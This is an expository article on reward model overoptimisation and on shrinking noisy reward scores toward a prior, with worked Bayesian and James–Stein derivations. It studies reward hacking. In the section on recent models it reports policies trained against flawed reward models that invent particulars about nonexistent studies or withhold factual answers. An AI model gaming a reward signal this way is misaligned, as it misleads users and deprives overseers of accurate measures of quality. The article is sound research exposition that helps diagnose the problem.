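# Shrinking noisy reward estimates toward a prior to reduce reward model overoptimisation

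## Noisy reward models and what happens when the highest score is chosen

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers from a language model, and to train the model to write answers that score well. The scores contain errors, so a search for high scores finds overrated answers along with good ones. If the search goes far enough, the true quality of the answers can stall or fall while the scores keep rising, which researchers call reward model overoptimisation. Shrinkage is a statistical correction that may help with part of this problem. It pulls each score toward the value expected before seeing it, and pulls harder when the score is less reliable.

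Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on training from human feedback, distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised language model really has become better at earning high scores, but those scores don't accurately measure what users want.

### Training a reward model and putting it to use

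The training data usually consists of comparisons. An annotator, human or machine, sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such marks into scores, developers assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, under which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

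If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The network is normally a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' choices, and the loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of that probability. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

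Preference labels are noisy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always marking the better answer, and 33.6% of them marked the worse one. Reward models add further errors. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small reward models from three model families on 20,000 pairs each, and these models put between 13% and 21% of unseen pairs in the wrong order.

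Best-of-N sampling is the simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the weights. In the common version, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the language model (the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the policy's answers become less like those of the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this training. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

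Researchers usually measure that departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats. It is zero for identical policies, and researchers often treat it as a measure of optimisation strength. For best-of-N, they don't have to estimate it, because it is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This bound is about 3.6 nats for the best of 100 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

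### Why the winning score is too high

Write V for the true reward of an answer, meaning how good it is by the standard the designers care about, U for the score the reward model gives it, and X for the error. Then

$$U = V + X,$$

which is so far only a definition. The content comes with assumptions about X, and the mildest is that errors average zero whatever the true rewards are. "Noise" is a slightly odd word for these errors. A trained network normally returns the same score each time it meets the same answer, so X does not jitter like the reading on a bathroom scale. It is fixed for every answer and looks random only across many answers. A mean of zero says that overrated and underrated answers balance out over that whole collection.

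Now pick the answer with the highest score. Its error is positive on average, and the proof is short. Call the chosen answer w and the truly best answer k. The chosen answer has a score at least as high as k's and a true reward no higher than k's, so

$$X_w = U_w - V_w \;\ge\; U_k - V_k = X_k.$$

The error of k averages zero because k was chosen without using its score. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever make an answer other than k win.

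Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, published in *Management Science*. The paper describes decision analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest, which on average turns out to be worth less than estimated. Choosing the highest estimate is enough to cause this, even if no individual estimate is biased. Related problems were already known, and the paper cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding and a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on revenue estimates for capital projects.

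Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one, and the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The overestimate grows with more options, to about two standard deviations for 30, according to the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the options differ in value, though more slowly than the 2006 article reported, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, but the expected overestimate is still 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original article. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

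A case closer to reward models has 100 answers of varying quality, with true rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one) and errors drawn independently from the same distribution. Each score is the sum of the two, so it has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Because true reward and error have the same distribution, each makes up half of that score on average, or about 1.77.

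The same calculation for other batch sizes gives these averages:

| Answers sampled (N) | Highest score | True reward of that answer | True reward of the best answer in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The highest-scoring answer is still a good one. A random pick would average zero, and even a judge that made no errors would average only 2.51 when choosing from 100 answers. With only these scores to go on, the best choice is the highest one, but its score tends to overestimate its true reward. Someone who knew the two variances would halve every score to get the posterior mean, which is right on average. In this example, true reward keeps rising with N, though more and more slowly, rather than falling.

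### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Real reward models can do worse than that. At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation, which others had often noticed but seldom quantified. Paying people to judge answers at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Then they optimised a GPT-3 language model against a proxy, by best-of-N or by PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

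The proxy score kept going up. The gold score rose, levelled off and came down. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. Here α sets the size of the gains and β how fast they erode. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Neither formula comes from a theory; Gao and colleagues tried various forms and kept those that fitted best, and they concede that the second cannot hold close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The first has a better pedigree than most fitted curves. They settled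 on it with data up to N = 1,000 and only afterwards ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, to check it.

Performance improved smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For best-of-N, α and β both changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes and only β fell as the reward model grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and improved less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get comparable results, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Most runs had no KL penalty, because Gao and colleagues had found that adding one widened the gap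 between proxy and gold scores.

More training comparisons helped too, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly beat chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times instead of once left it unchanged. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a rule for the height of the peak. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they found that the highest gold gain tracks $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for their smallest proxy (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain. Under either form, the gain grows slowly with more data. $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% when M grows 500-fold. The theory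 behind the rule treats optimisation as choosing among independent normal draws using only noisy comparisons, which is closely related to the 100-answer example.

All of these experiments use the gold model as a stand-in for human preferences, so they don't measure how its scores differ from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In the 2022 experiments, the gold and proxy models were also both GPT-3 models, so their errors may resemble each other more than a person's errors resemble a network's.

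### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

The 100-answer example shows regressional Goodhart, in which the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the measure was observed, and the measure's old relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores for length even when the extra words are padding. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for instance,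 but lengthening an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent exploits the measure to serve its own goals.

Shrinkage targets regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The size of the effect follows from the variances of the true reward and the error. Gao and colleagues show that when the true reward V and the error X are independent and normal, the expected true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the score. That fraction is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), or one half in the example above. Because it is positive, noise of this kind cannot produce the falling half of their curves, and they conclude that either the errors have some other distribution or another Goodhart effect is at work. They suspect extremal Goodhart, and they link α to the regressional loss and β mostly to the extremal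 one. This link is a plausible conjecture. If it is right, shrinkage can correct the gap that opens between score and true reward from the start of optimisation, but will do little about the later downturn.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always reduce true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that if every score were too high by the same constant, the ranking would be perfect and best-of-N would do no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four ways true reward can change as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimisation makes more common.

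### The rise and fall in recent models

The same pattern appears in newer models than the GPT-3 models Gao and colleagues studied. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an open 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on medical questions. The reward came from GPT-4o mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell much more steeply, dropping 22 points from their peak within 600 steps. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not make one set of scores fall while the other rose. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's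 errors could have this effect if they changed as the model changed.

GPT-4o mini with a checklist is a prompted judge, not a reward model trained on comparisons. For trained reward models, Wang and colleagues found a milder effect under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gold score flattened out while the proxy score climbed, and by the end of training 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain. The gold score never dropped more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, the drop was larger than in runs with tighter ones (0.067 standard deviations against at most 0.007), but still small. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports the selection effect in models that control robots. As N grows, selection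 increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too high.

Wang and colleagues also found that the errors were far from independent noise. Reward models built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident invented detail than to honest admissions of uncertainty, and policies trained against them made up particulars about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes. Reward models built on Llama gave high scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained against them left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Errors like these have the same sign across a class of answers. They may nearly cancel out over the answers a language model gives before optimisation, but training moves the model toward the class that the reward model overrates.

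## The case for shrinking each score toward a prior

Supporters of shrinkage want to correct the overestimate in a winning score before anyone acts on it. The developer first states how good answers tend to be, how much their quality varies and how noisy the scores are. The developer then uses Bayes' rule to turn each score into an expected true reward, and picks the answer with the highest one.

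### From business decisions to AI agents

Smith and Winkler proposed shrinking estimates toward a prior as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. Analysts first assign a prior distribution to the true values of all the options and describe how accurate their estimates are. Once the estimates are in, they compute a posterior distribution and rank the options by their posterior means. Smith and Winkler describe the result as "disciplined skepticism". An executive has good reason to distrust a glowing recommendation, but instinct doesn't tell her how much to discount it. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends the same procedure and calls the solution "rather straightforward".

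An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated measurements of an option whose true value is fixed. But a decision maker has the estimate and doesn't know the true value, so she needs the average true value of all the options that would have received a similar estimate. For example, someone who scores 150 on an IQ test should expect a lower score on a second test, because true scores of 150 are rare and some people reach 150 partly by luck. If the two tests correlate at 0.9 and the population average is 100, the expected second score is 145.

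Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar position in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), where he argues against ranking charities by rough estimates of the good done per dollar. If donors take such estimates at face value, a wild guess counts as much as a careful measurement, and nobody has a reason to check a spectacular claim. His plainest example compares two restaurants, one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars and one with three reviews averaging 5. Most people would trust the first rating more. The site BeerAdvocate adjusted for this with a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would give the first restaurant 4.70 and the second 3.97.

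In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where volunteers do AI safety research, applied the idea to artificial agents. The *AISC team report* considers an agent that has only a proxy for the goal its designers care about. If the agent has the right beliefs about how the proxy relates to the goal, its best policy is to maximise the expected true value, and it gains nothing by optimising less than fully. The team doubted that a real agent could have such beliefs.

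### The posterior mean and its error

Suppose the true reward V of an answer comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the score is U = V + X, where the error X is normal with mean zero and variance σ² and independent of V. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of V given the score is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(V-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(U-V)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

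The exponent is quadratic in V, so the posterior distribution is normal too. Completing the square gives its mean, which is an average of m and U weighted by the inverse of each variance:

$$E[V \mid U] = \frac{m/\tau^2 + U/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/\sigma^2} = m + b\,(U-m), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The shrinkage factor b lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the score is nearly exact, so the estimate stays close to U, and close to 0 when the score is very noisy, so the estimate is close to m.

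The raw score misses the true reward by X, so its mean squared error is σ². The shrunken score misses by $bX - (1-b)(V-m)$. The two parts are independent and average zero, so the mean squared error is

$$b^2\sigma^2 + (1-b)^2\tau^2 = \frac{\tau^4\sigma^2 + \sigma^4\tau^2}{(\tau^2+\sigma^2)^2} = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} = b\,\sigma^2.$$

In the earlier example with 100 answers, both variances were 1, so b is one half and shrinkage cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5. This calculation depends only on the means, the variances, and V and X being uncorrelated. The claim that no other formula does better relies on normality. With some heavy-tailed errors, the best correction is not a fixed fraction of the score.

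Shrinkage does not improve the estimate for every answer. For an answer with true reward V, the expected squared error after shrinkage is $(1-b)^2(V-m)^2 + b^2\sigma^2$. This exceeds σ², the expected squared error of the raw score, when V is more than $\sigma\sqrt{(1+b)/(1-b)}$ away from the prior mean. In the 100-answer example that distance is 1.73, and about 8% of answers lie beyond it. Shrinkage makes the estimates for these answers worse on average, but improves the others enough to halve the overall error.

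The formula also explains the ten extra beer reviews. An average of v independent reviews has noise variance σ²/v, so its weight is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/v} = \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

This matches BeerAdvocate's rule if σ²/τ² is 10, that is, if the noise in one review has ten times the variance of quality among beers. The same arithmetic applies to an answer that several reward models have scored. If τ² and σ² are both 1, a single score gets a weight of one half and the average of four independent scores gets four fifths. But reward models trained on the same comparisons share some mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. Karnofsky applies the same idea more generally, putting more weight on conclusions that unrelated lines of analysis support.

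He also used the formula on a harder problem, known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands ten dollars and threatens some enormous harm if refused. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a harm so large that paying seems to have the higher expected value. Karnofsky takes a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and supposes that a claim of size X has an error whose standard deviation is also X. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics of the model for him. The posterior mean is

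$$\frac{X}{X^2+1},$$

which is 0.5 for X = 1, about 0.1 for X = 10 and about 0.01 for X = 100. Past X = 1, bigger claims deserve less weight. A reward model whose errors grew in step with its scores would call for the same treatment, and its most extravagant scores would mean almost nothing. The result depends on the normal prior. In the comments under the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting toward a prior but argued that a normal or log-normal one is wrong for the mugger.

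### Why the chosen answer no longer disappoints

A lower average error doesn't by itself cure the optimizer's curse, since the developer still selects the highest of many estimates. The cure comes from a property of conditional expectations. Let

$$\hat V_i = E[V_i \mid U_1, \dots, U_N]$$

be the posterior mean for answer i given all N scores, and let w be the answer with the highest posterior mean. Once the scores are in, they fix which answer w is. The expected true reward of the chosen answer, given the scores, is therefore its posterior mean:

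$$E[V_w \mid U_1, \dots, U_N] = \hat V_w.$$

Averaging both sides over all the sets of scores that could have come up gives

$$E[V_w - \hat V_w] = 0.$$

On average, the quality of the chosen answer equals its posterior mean. Raw scores lack this property because they are unbiased only for an answer chosen without looking at them.

The proof doesn't require normal distributions, and it holds for any N. It also holds for any rule that chooses an answer using only the scores, such as picking the one with the third-highest posterior mean. Of these rules, picking the answer with the highest posterior mean gives the developer the highest expected true reward. An answer's posterior mean is its expected true reward, and any other rule picks an answer whose posterior mean is no higher than $\hat V_w$.

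In the 100-answer example, shrinkage improves accuracy much more for the winner than for an ordinary answer. The winner's raw score has a mean squared error of about 3.7, mostly from overestimation, while its shrunken score has an error of 0.5, the same as every other answer's. The exceptional answers that shrinkage underestimates are not a problem here, because the developer sees only scores, not true rewards, and the underestimates and overestimates cancel out among answers with the same score.

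The proof assumes that the prior and the noise model are correct. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through Smith and Winkler's article, notes that the guarantee fails if the assumed prior differs from the true distribution of values. The *AISC team report* adds that a posterior mean computed from a wrong prior is only a proxy, so maximising it can lead to overoptimisation again.

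### Learning the prior from the scores

A developer may not know what m and τ² should be. Choosing m is especially hard for reward models because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary, so a sensible value for one model may be far off for another. But a batch of scores contains information about both m and τ².

Smith and Winkler's more elaborate model treats the average true value as uncertain too. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains, each estimate then shrinks toward a mixture of the original prior mean and the average of all the estimates. If the developer's uncertainty about m has variance ω², the batch average gets a weight of

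$$\frac{N/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}{N/(\tau^2+\sigma^2) + 1/\omega^2}.$$

With all three variances equal to 1, the batch's average score gets two thirds of the weight in estimating the mean when there are four answers, and 98% when there are 100. The developer's initial guess about the mean hardly matters in a large batch.

A famous result in statistics goes further and drops the prior altogether. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that when someone estimates three or more means at once, using each measurement as it stands is not the best policy, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula that does better. Take N scores with independent normal errors of known variance σ², and choose any fixed number m in advance. Let $S = \sum_i (U_i - m)^2$. The James–Stein estimate is

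$$\hat V_i = m + \left(1 - \frac{(N-2)\,\sigma^2}{S}\right)(U_i - m).$$

The James–Stein estimator has lower total expected squared error than the raw scores for every possible set of true rewards, so the true rewards need not come from a normal distribution, or from any distribution.

The proof takes a few lines. Write c for the constant that the formula sets to N − 2. Expanding the squared error gives the raw error, plus $c^2\sigma^4/S$, minus a cross term, $2c\sigma^2\sum_i X_i(U_i-m)/S$. For normal errors, integration by parts gives $E[X_i\,g(U)] = \sigma^2 E[\partial g/\partial U_i]$ for well-behaved functions g, and this turns the expected cross term into $2c(N-2)\sigma^4E[1/S]$. The total is then

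$$N\sigma^2 - \left(2c(N-2) - c^2\right)\sigma^4\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\right],$$

which is smallest when c = N − 2. The saving is then $(N-2)^2\sigma^4E[1/S]$, which is positive whenever N is at least 3. If every true reward equals m, the total error drops from Nσ² to 2σ². If the true rewards lie far from m, then S is large, the formula hardly moves the scores and the saving is close to zero. A bad choice of m therefore wastes the opportunity but does no harm in total. A developer who prefers to shrink toward the batch average needs at least four answers, and N − 3 replaces N − 2 in the formula.

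If the true rewards come from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², the average value of (N − 2)σ²/S is exactly σ²/(τ² + σ²), which is 1 − b. James and Stein's formula is therefore in effect the Bayesian posterior mean, with the shrinkage factor estimated from the scores.

The guarantee applies only to the total expected squared error, so individual estimates can get worse. For example, if ten answers are scored with noise variance 1, and nine have a true reward of 0 while one has a true reward of 5, shrinking toward 0 reduces the total from 10 to about 8.0. The expected squared error falls from 1 to about 0.6 for each of the nine ordinary answers, but rises from 1 to about 2.7 for the outstanding one. Best-of-N would nearly always return the outstanding answer, so in this example James–Stein shrinkage worsens the estimate for the answer that the developer will use. The Bayesian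 proof avoids this problem only by assuming that the prior gives the right frequency of outstanding answers.

Recent work on experiments uses a version that lets reliability vary. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several treatments, such as versions of a web page, and adopt the one with the best result. Their empirical Bayes formula moves each treatment's average toward the average over all treatments, with weight

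$$\alpha_k = \frac{\hat\sigma_\mu^2}{\hat\sigma_\mu^2 + \widehat{se}_k^2}$$

on the treatment's own result. Here $\hat\sigma_\mu^2$ estimates how much the true effects differ between treatments, and $\widehat{se}_k$ is the standard error for treatment k. Berman and colleagues list two weaknesses. With few treatments, the estimate of $\hat\sigma_\mu^2$ is itself noisy, and when one treatment is far better than the rest, the formula underrates it.

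Researchers have also applied James and Stein's idea to training language models, though for a different purpose. When a program can check answers, as with maths problems, the trainer usually subtracts a prompt's average reward from each answer's reward, so that the update depends on whether the answer did better than expected. This average is noisy when there are only a few answers per prompt. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) move each prompt's average toward the average of the whole batch. Their optimal weight on the batch average is v/(s + v), where v is the noise variance of a prompt's average and s is the variance of the true averages across prompts. If prompts' success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight would be one third with four answers per prompt and one ninth with 16.

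Rewards of this kind are not normally distributed, so James and Stein's guarantee does not directly apply. Zeng and colleagues derive their weight without assuming a particular distribution. In tests with 64 questions per batch and four answers to each, Qwen models learned maths better with the shrunken averages than with ordinary ones. This is decent evidence that pooling helps with noisy averages. It doesn't show whether pooling helps with overrated answers, because the method changes only the amount the trainer subtracts from each answer's reward, not the reward itself.

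### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the answers to a prompt share the same m and b, the posterior mean $m + b(U_i - m)$ increases with $U_i$, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest posterior mean. Best-of-N therefore returns the same answer as before, although the developer has a better forecast of how good it is. The James–Stein formula has the same limitation because it multiplies every distance from m by the same factor. (The factor can fall below zero, which would reverse the ranking, so statisticians normally set it to zero in that case.) In reinforcement learning, a shared b scales down every difference in reward, which has the same effect as a larger KL penalty.

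Berman and colleagues distinguish the amount by which the winner's estimate can exceed its own true value from the amount by which it can exceed the best option's true value. The first amount minus the second is the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. In the 100-answer example, the winning score is 1.77 above the winner's true reward and 1.04 above the best answer's, so the regret is 0.73. Halving every score reduces the 1.77 to zero but leaves the regret at 0.73, because the regret depends only on which answer the developer chose.

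Shrinking the scores of two options toward their common average can't change which one ranks higher, even if one score is more reliable than the other. One score starts above the average and the other below it, and shrinkage doesn't move either past the average. Berman and colleagues recommend that managers who only want to pick the better of two treatments use the uncorrected averages.

To change the choice, the developer needs a reason to treat some answers differently from others. Take two answers whose true rewards come from the same prior, with m = 0 and τ² = 1:

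| | Score | Noise variance (σ²) | Shrinkage factor (b) | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Answer B | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.28 |

A has almost twice B's score, but B is the better choice. A still has about a 29% chance of being the better answer under these assumptions. The result also depends on how well the developer knows the noise, because A would be the better choice if its noise variance were below about 1.34.

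Knowing each answer's noise variance can help a lot in a large batch. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers have A's noise variance and 50 have B's, all with the same prior. The highest raw score nearly always belongs to one of the noisier answers, and the winner's true reward averages about 1.2. Ranking by posterior mean raises that average to about 2.0, while a judge that made no errors would reach 2.5. If a developer knew only the average noise variance and shrank every score by the same factor, the average would stay at 1.2.

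The *AISC team report* describes a simulation along these lines, in which the proxy was close to the true value for "safe" actions and barely related to it for "unsafe" ones. In the pooled data, expected true value fell at the highest proxy values because unsafe actions were so common there. An agent that knew which actions were unsafe could ignore their proxy values and keep optimising among the safe actions.

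Different prior means can also reverse the ranking of two answers. If both answers have b = 0.5, a score of 2.0 with a prior mean of 0 shrinks to 1.0, while a score of 1.6 with a prior mean of 1 shrinks to 1.3. The prior mean might depend on the kind of answer, such as whether it cites a source that a program has confirmed to exist.

Shrinkage can favour an unreliable score, because it raises scores that fall below the prior mean. With A's and B's noise variances, scores of −3.0 and −1.6 would shrink to −0.75 and −1.28, and the noisier answer would rank higher. Ord makes the same point in his comments on Karnofsky's essay, saying that he would adjust a below-average estimate upward. Pessimism, by contrast, lowers uncertain scores whether they are above or below the mean.

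Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* disagreed about how often the correction matters. One said that it would seldom change which option ranks first and is mainly useful for budgeting for a worse result. Another asked for a case in which the decision does change, and a third gave an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled as holding 50 coins. The labels on nine other boxes are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they range from 36 to 60. All nine boxes actually hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than if they had picked the accurately labelled one.

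Several readers objected that 60 is still the best bet for someone who knows nothing about how the contents vary. They were right that the dice alone don't settle this, but the labels give some evidence of that variation. The labels have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between boxes. The shrinkage factor is 5 divided by 71.5, or about 0.07. Shrinking the label of 60 toward the average label of 48.6 gives 49.4, just below the exact 50. The margin is small, and the estimate of real variation comes from only nine numbers.

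If an option's value is known, its score doesn't shrink at all. A more accurate forecast can change a developer's decision to fall back on a vetted standard reply, or to pay for another hundred samples, even if the ranking of the sampled answers stays the same. GiveWell faces this kind of choice because it funds programmes that clear a fixed bar of cost-effectiveness. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell explains that it guards against the optimizer's curse mostly by adjusting the key inputs of its models. In its analysis of vitamin A supplements, for instance, it moves the measured treatment effects closer to what it finds plausible. This practice fits Karnofsky's earlier expectation that a formal prior would be hard to justify for charities.

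### Accurate scores and poor choices

A language model judge's scores can correlate with reference labels overall and still be a poor guide to which answer to a prompt is best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Across all prompts and answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. But choosing the judge's top answer for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick.

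The judge's scores agreed with the labels mostly on which prompts get better answers, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between scores and labels was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied in two thirds of comparisons.

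Landesberg tested a method similar to shrinkage, though not shrinkage itself, on five judges using a shared sample of 500 prompts. He fitted a curve that converts each judge's scores into predictions of the labels and never falls as the score rises. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered the share of the possible improvement by about 0.3 percentage points. A curve that never falls cannot put a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, and shrinkage with a common m and b is a straight line with the same property. The experiment confirms the arithmetic on real judges, since the scores became better predictions without leading to better choices.

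Landesberg also tried adding the length of each answer to the prediction. This resembles a prior mean that differs between answers, so it could change the ranking, and it did. The overall correlation rose by 38% and the share of the possible improvement rose by 2.6 points, but agreement with the labels about which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg's explanation is that length broke ties, which helped a little even though longer answers were not reliably better. A prior mean based on a weak cue may do little more than break ties.

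Better measurement helped more than any recalibration. On 7,000 pairs of answers, some of them very easy, GPT-5 captured 21% of the possible improvement when it scored each answer alone and 61% when it compared the two directly. But with four answers and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

Landesberg's result on uncertainty is more hopeful for supporters of shrinkage. Landesberg tested what predicts when consulting the reference labels is better than trusting the judge. A small gap between the top two scores predicted this poorly. The width of a confidence interval, or disagreement between resampled judgements, was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.26 with the gain from consulting the labels. A judge's uncertainty therefore contains some information about where its choices go wrong. However, the correlation is weak,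 and it concerns which prompts to check. To change the winner, shrinkage requires information about which of several answers to the same prompt has the less reliable score.

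## The case against relying on the prior

The proof that a chosen answer is, on average, as good as its posterior mean requires the prior and the noise model to be correct. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that nobody can count on this, and he withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes regressional Goodhart.

Demski was replying to another alignment researcher, Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong (2019) had argued in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that an AI system can cope with badly specified goals if it treats its designers' instructions as evidence about what they want, and allows for their narrowness and overconfidence. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* similarly argues that maximising expected utility can work fine as long as the calculation includes all our uncertainty and knowledge.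 Much of the dispute is about whether any real calculation could include all of this.

### Averaging imperfect reward functions

Suppose a developer doesn't know which of several reward functions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ describes what people want, and gives each a probability $w_i$. The expected true reward of an answer a is then

$$\hat V(a) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(a).$$

This weighted average is itself a reward function. If none of its components is exactly right, the average probably isn't either. Goodhart's law is a warning about optimising functions that are nearly right, so Demski asks why mixing several of them should make optimisation safe.

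A natural reply is that the mixture is closer to the truth and so withstands more optimisation before it fails. Demski grants that this may be so, but calls it a difference of degree and suspects the mixture would break down about as badly under tremendous pressure. But a difference of degree may be all that matters to a developer who samples 100 answers and stops. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as predicting that optimising an imperfect proxy past a critical point lowers true performance. Moving that point further out would be useful even if nobody could remove it.

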